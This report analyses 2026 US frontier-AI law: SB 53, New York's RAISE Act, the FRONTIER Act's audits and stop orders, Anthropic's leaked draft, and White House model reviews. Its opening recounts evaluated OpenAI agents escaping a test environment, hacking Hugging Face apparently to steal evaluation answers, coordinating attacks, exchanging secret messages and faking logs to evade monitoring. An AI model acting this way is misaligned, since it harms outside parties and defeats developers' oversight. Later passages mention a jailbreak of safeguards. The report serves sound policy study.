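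A much larger test came in the summer, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, found a software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

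In the state's view, SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The act excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to provoke it, and this one was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that it didn't have to report the deception, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act doesn't explain how to judge that.

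The number of incidents developers have reported is not public, since the reports are confidential and the first summary isn't due until 2027. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the cost of compliance either. Calder's cost should be trivial, since its report contains only what a company would know about its own product. Large developers have more to write, but the biggest already had frameworks, and the act allows them to publish the report as part of a model's ordinary technical documentation. Costs would rise most for a company that crosses $500 million in revenue without a safety team.

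One framework did visibly affect a company's conduct. In August OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be the first to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards. SB 53 gave the company a legal reason to follow its framework, but it had also just suffered an embarrassing break-out, so it is unclear how much the law influenced the decision. Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

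California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which long predate frontier AI. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Both remedies go well beyond SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

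### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. As passed, the act was stricter than SB 53 because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California never adopted a safety standard of this kind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

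New York's additions are mostly administrative. A large developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will oversee large developers and publish yearly reports, so New York will have staff assigned to read the filings. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet. The faster deadline helps only with incidents that count as reportable, and it would not have resolved the doubt about whether the Hugging Face attack did.

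Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws as one based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law gives companies that sell nationally a third set of state duties to track. A laboratory with a compliance department can presumably reuse much of its California paperwork, unless Congress pre-empts the state laws first. In September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois also called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

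### Does disclosure reduce the danger?

A large laboratory could comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model that it has found gives expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon. If its framework promises that a senior committee will review any such finding, the committee could approve the release, and the laboratory could publish an accurate summary and sell the model the same afternoon. The public would learn of the danger no earlier than the people who might exploit it. Moses (2026) likewise complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing in Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

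Defenders of disclosure mostly accept this but argue that it is too early to write the standard. The American Enterprise Institute considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, the biological-weapon summary is already useful, because a legislature can act on it, a court can use it to show what the company knew, and customers can refuse to buy.

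The events of 2026 support part of that reply. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on the gap between OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing and its conduct, and it alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. He could make that argument because the promises were in writing. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. According to Moses, California has also created a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

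But little of this evidence came through SB 53's channels. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to admit its part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed to look at only 18 days and not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. Bonta needed subpoenas, and he accuses OpenAI in his complaint of answering them with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A less forthcoming company could have withheld much more without breaking the incident-reporting rule. It is plausible that disclosure laws supply the evidence for stronger action, but so far the support for that claim comes mainly from disclosures the law did not require.

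The attack is also weaker evidence for pre-approval than it first appears, because one of the two models involved was unreleased and both were running in OpenAI's own tests. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale would have had no reason to intervene. A licence covering development could have helped if it had required secure test environments and someone had inspected them. SB 53 at least applies at this stage, because large developers must address internal use in their frameworks and send the state summaries of the risks.

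Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. The most obvious fix would be to drop the condition in SB 53 that makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without that condition, the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable within 15 days of its discovery. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents during testing on more than 80 other occasions, and many of those would probably have been reportable too. The Office of Emergency Services would then need staff who could tell which reports mattered.

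## Audits and stop orders in the FRONTIER Act and its rivals

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Had it been law, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack, because the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill would also make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a model off the market. Developers would not need permission to release a model, so the bill falls between disclosure and licensing.

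In June the same two sponsors had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The July bill kept the draft's auditors but narrowed its override of state law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

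### Three sizes of developer

The bill covers every company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties as companies grow. Calder is in the lowest tier. Two more invented companies, Pell and Norcross, illustrate the higher tiers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Calder: no revenue yet, $300 million spent | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
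| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Pell: $400 million revenue, $2.5 billion spent | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Norcross: $45 billion revenue, $60 billion spent | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

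A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. Calder, for example, would stay there even if it spent $12 billion from investors on building the most capable model in the world, as long as it used the model only for its own research. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap or extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

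Calder's report would look much like the one SB 53 requires. But SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover a company of Calder's size, while the FRONTIER Act would expose Calder to fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that the bill focuses only on a handful of companies and not on startups. That is true of the audits, but the rules on incident reports and stop orders apply to every frontier developer.

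Pell's duties also resemble SB 53's, with two additions. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so Pell could no longer protect itself by promising very little. An outside auditor would check every year whether Pell had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial stake in Pell, but wouldn't need a licence. Pell would pay the auditor, and the payment couldn't depend on the result.

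Pell must also register, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The form covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a registration, which makes the requirement weaker than a licence. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the other transparency rules.

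### Licences for the auditors

Norcross would need a second kind of outside examiner, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. Pell's auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, while a verification organisation judges whether those promises and the safeguards behind them are good enough. To meet its standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

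Suppose Norcross expects $20 billion of benefits from a model, and the verifier estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. On the simplest reading of the standard, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If the verifier puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by that much, since researchers have no agreed way to measure such risks. The standard also allows more danger from a more useful model, and it lets benefits to Norcross's customers offset risks to everyone else.

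The verifier would have access to Norcross's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send an assessment to Norcross and the Commerce Department at the same time, so that Norcross could not negotiate over a draft first. Norcross would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, Norcross would have to send that opinion to the department and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident.

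Norcross could still sell a model that failed. The bill fines a developer for withholding records or missing a deadline, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the department might be able to require some corrections by regulation. Otherwise, the pressure to follow that advice comes from bad publicity and the Secretary's power to halt the model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

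In this system, the verifier holds the licence. To get one, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The department must find every element of the plan adequate before granting the licence. It must withdraw the licence if the verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. It must also do so if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it.

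This last rule gives verifiers a good reason to be strict. Norcross chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, so a verifier that couldn't lose its licence might win business by being lenient. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, favours the arrangement because competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law, though this argument depends on there being several verifiers.

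Verifiers may be scarce. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one, and most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of those companies or received funding from it. Strict independence rules would exclude many of these people, but looser rules would allow the conflicts of interest they are meant to prevent. A verifier that has spent years building a team for two or three clients could also lose its business over one bad assessment. The bill tries to ease these problems by letting verifiers hire specialist subcontractors and by shielding verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury that they can trace to the verifier's wilful misconduct. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

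A shortage of verifiers would not stop releases at first. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never starts. But once that licence is issued, all of these developers face the same deadline. If six of them need a verifier and the only one available can handle two, the other four risk fines of up to $1 million a day, and the verifier can charge almost anything. The bill also gives no grace period to a developer whose verifier loses its licence. Calder would face none of this until it grew into the top tier, when it would have 90 days to find a verifier.

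### An emergency order, day by day

The FRONTIER Act's stop order applies to developers of every size. Suppose Calder has been selling its model since 1 March, and at the end of the month the Secretary of Commerce decides that the model gives users real help with a biological weapon.

The Secretary must first make a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be on SB 53's scale, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of such harm. Under a literal reading, a model could qualify as soon as that chance exists, even if the harm is years away, though a court might well require more urgency.

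Calder normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary considers the danger too urgent for that, they must explain why in writing. The **provisional order** takes effect when Calder receives it and lasts at most 45 days, so an order received on 1 April would end by 16 May. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. The order can halt the whole model or only certain uses or customers, and it must include the conditions for lifting it.

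Calder has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it applies on 11 April, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 11 May. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. This protects Calder less than it appears to, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, decides whether the Secretary has met that burden.

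To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a **final order** before the provisional one runs out. This requires a full written finding with facts and reasons and, if the department has published relevant test methods, an assessment using them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A final order issued on 15 May would run until 13 August. By then, Calder's only product would have been off the market for four and a half months, even without a renewal.

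Until 15 May, Calder can challenge the order in court only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who would have weighed the evidence differently must still leave a reasonable order in place. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Breaking it can cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who breaks it wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

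The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds Calder, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. If Calder had published the weights in March, the order would probably not bind a stranger who downloaded them and works alone.

The procedure is much more careful than an open-ended power to halt models, but it depends on the Secretary knowing about the danger. At Norcross, a verifier with full access must report it. Nobody at Calder has that duty, so the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, government testing or the press. A dangerous model from a small company could therefore stay on sale longer than one from a large company. But a stop order would hurt Calder far more than Norcross, which has other models to sell.

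### Which state laws would survive

The bill would pre-empt state rules on what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports to government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would restrict a narrower range of state laws, but with no end date.

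Pre-emption would also stop states from licensing frontier developers. The clause on audits bars a state from making developers obtain a certificate, registration "or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. California could not enact the compulsory independent verification that Governor Newsom asked his agencies to study in September.

States would keep their general laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, and their rules on children's safety and on their own use of AI. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, since unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because how a company treats its staff is outside the three subjects. That matters because the federal bill has no such protection,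 although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protection among the contents of the June draft. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for the federal fines, but their legislatures could no longer change the standard being enforced.

The drafting leaves two problems. First, states may not adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a company and a state could argue for years over whether SB 53, which is already in force, counts as new. Second, pre-emption has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If SB 53 were pre-empted immediately, no law in the country might require Norcross to publish or follow a safety framework in the meantime.

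The sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of fifty state regimes, but the state laws passed so far are fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the strictest state proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. A company that already complies with SB 53 would therefore save less from a single national rule than the sponsors' language suggests. The saving could grow if states pass stronger laws, but replacing those laws with a national rule would also be a greater loss to people who want them.

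### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft put into legal language a framework the company had released in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had described that framework as an attempt to set the terms of the debate.

The draft superficially resembles the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that outside evaluators would check the laboratories' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A laboratory could pay its evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result. The harm thresholds are the same as the Act's. But evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and they could certify their own competence. Hashim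 (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Norcross would have a strong incentive to choose such an evaluator, and because the draft doesn't license evaluators, officials would have no licence to revoke. The draft would probably produce more evaluators than the FRONTIER Act, and sooner, but nobody would have checked whether they were any good.

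Anthropic's draft would also let a model stay on sale until a judge ruled on stopping it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act Calder's model comes off the market on 1 April and the dispute is heard later. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its own case, independently of any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If the evidence could reasonably support either side, the Secretary's order would stand under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the department would still have to persuade the judge that it was right.

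The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. This omission seems to be the hardest of the draft's faults to defend and the easiest to fix.

Anthropic's draft would pre-empt the same state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports as the FRONTIER Act, but according to Hashim it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Because the draft would override the state laws without creating a federal power to write new rules, any tightening would need another act of Congress. Hashim does say the draft has better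 provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He described the text as a partial translation of the company's framework, written for a few congressional offices, and said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He noted that the harm thresholds came from Californian law. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that officials never use the power, but maintained that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse.

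In early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried in translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the pre-emption clause was too broad and that he had not read the draft himself, because the company had never meant it as a serious attempt to pass a bill. He also regretted presenting it in a way that made it look like a finished bill. The explanation is plausible, but lawmakers who receive legal text from a leading AI company may reasonably assume the company would accept it.

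### How much power to give the executive

Anthropic has recent reasons to worry about abuse. The administration had intervened against frontier models in June 2026 without a specific statute, and Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. Hashim thinks the draft reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Even if that is right, other developers face the same danger. A Secretary who can shut down a company's only product for six weeks before a judge reviews the evidence can also extract favours by threatening to do it, and Calder would be easier to threaten than Norcross.

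Amodei also argues that court review may make an agency stricter, because an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge has to collect proper evidence. In his view, an agency that can block models at will never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving things too easily. He gives no example of either kind of agency in the post. His argument also works better against an unlimited power to block than against the FRONTIER Act, which already requires written findings, a hearing and eventual court review.

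Mowshowitz (2026) argues the opposite in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino had compared the draft to the rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, where officials can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He would have the government take the model down first and argue afterwards. He acknowledges the risk of abuse, but thinks a formal power that companies can quickly challenge is better than the improvised interventions of June.

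Going to court first need not take long. As Mowshowitz notes, the American labour department must ask a court to stop an imminent danger at a workplace, but the judge can grant a temporary order before the employer has heard of the case. The real obstacles in Anthropic's draft are the heavy burden on the department and the one-sided list of harms, and Congress could remove both while keeping the judge. It could also amend the FRONTIER Act to let the Secretary act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, a week. Calder would then lose seven days to a bad order instead of 45.

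The FRONTIER Act would limit the executive by making its emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued without following the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An administration could try to avoid it by citing trade policy or some other ground, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

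The European Union can already order a general-purpose model off the market, though its AI Act doesn't require a company to get permission before releasing one. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, and requiring the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It doesn't have to find an imminent catastrophe first, as the American Secretary would. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company as small as Calder could face a fine larger than its annual sales.

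### Where the American proposals stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress after its introduction. In early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since 23 July. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Trahan proposed revisions in November, and a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, had reached the outline stage. Everett and Gold reported in the autumn that bipartisan Senate talks over a power to block releases had stalled.

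Anthropic has largely moved on from its draft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei published an essay on 30 November with five proposals for Congress. In his December post he listed them as internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies with access like an employee's, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and limits on the pace of development when safety requires them. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, nearly the reverse of what the draft provided. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write legislative text again, and thought an informal framework for lawmakers to borrow from might work better.

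The FRONTIER Act will lapse, along with S. 2938, if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

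## The American model reviews of 2026, voluntary in law

In June 2026, the month before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Trump administration kept models from two companies off the general market. No statute required developers to get its consent, and the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June expressly avoided creating such a requirement. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and before the end of the month White House officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Critics call this de facto licensing. The White House replies that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

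### From Mythos to the executive order

The administration first opposed this kind of oversight. On its first day in office, it rescinded a Biden-era rule that made AI companies give the government their safety test results. Its attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Models that find software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so officials wanted to see such models early.

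The president's supporters disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a letter in which more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. The prevailing view inside the White House, however, was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. The White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

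The review in the May draft seems to have been voluntary, although The Next Web described it as mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable differences between the draft and the revised order: a cut from 90 days to 30 and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce. Trump signed the revised order privately on 2 June. Sean Cooksey of BGR thought Sacks had won little beyond a delay, and that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

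### What the order asks of a developer

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) told officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not use the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. If Calder's model were poor at hacking, the order would not cover it, even though most of the American bills would.

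The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model was covered and, if so, give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model before the public did.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Suppose Calder wants to give partners the model on 15 February and start selling it on 1 March. The government's 30 days would then begin on 16 January. Calder would have to ask even earlier whether the order covered its model, and the order sets no deadline for an answer. It also sets no limit on how long partners may have exclusive access. The process could therefore take much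 longer than 30 days, although Calder could lawfully skip it.

One clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore can't use this part of the order to require a licence, but the clause doesn't stop them from relying on another law. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. If officials began treating the review as compulsory, Calder could not sue to enforce the clause on licensing.

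Because the reviews are voluntary, they also worry people who want more oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the reviews could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing funds, so it was unclear who would pay for the work.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

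Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government and outside testers to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, so it had already done much of what the new order called for.

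Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the administration heard about it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department directing it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

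The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said it could help someone make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said it had exposed only minor weaknesses that other companies' public models could also find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later added that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described the testers' view accurately, the department's experts did not share the alarm that led to the recall.

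Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement. Export regulations let the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

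The legal basis was shaky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question is an export at all. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a Fable user receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

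The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in America as an export. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority at least plausible, especially over the weights or particular dangerous answers. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

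The department eased its controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote on 26 June that the safeguards were now good enough for a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 without an export licence. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's explanation that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

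Fable 5 had been unavailable for nineteen days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research.

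### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still off the market, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI said the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's own safety framework.

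OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 for selected customers only. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The company called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want this kind of process to become the norm.

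The request had no legal force, and officials cited no statute requiring OpenAI to comply. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. The launch followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited one.

A White House official disputed that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. By this account, OpenAI consulted the government voluntarily and set its own launch date.

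### A framework that only some companies have seen

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework required by the June order. On 4 August it briefed companies in Washington, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It decided not to publish the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

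Reports differ on how many small companies attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Both could be right if officials invited a few small firms and left out the rest.

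People who attended the briefings described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This would make the tests more realistic, but a company loses more from each day of delay once its model is finished.

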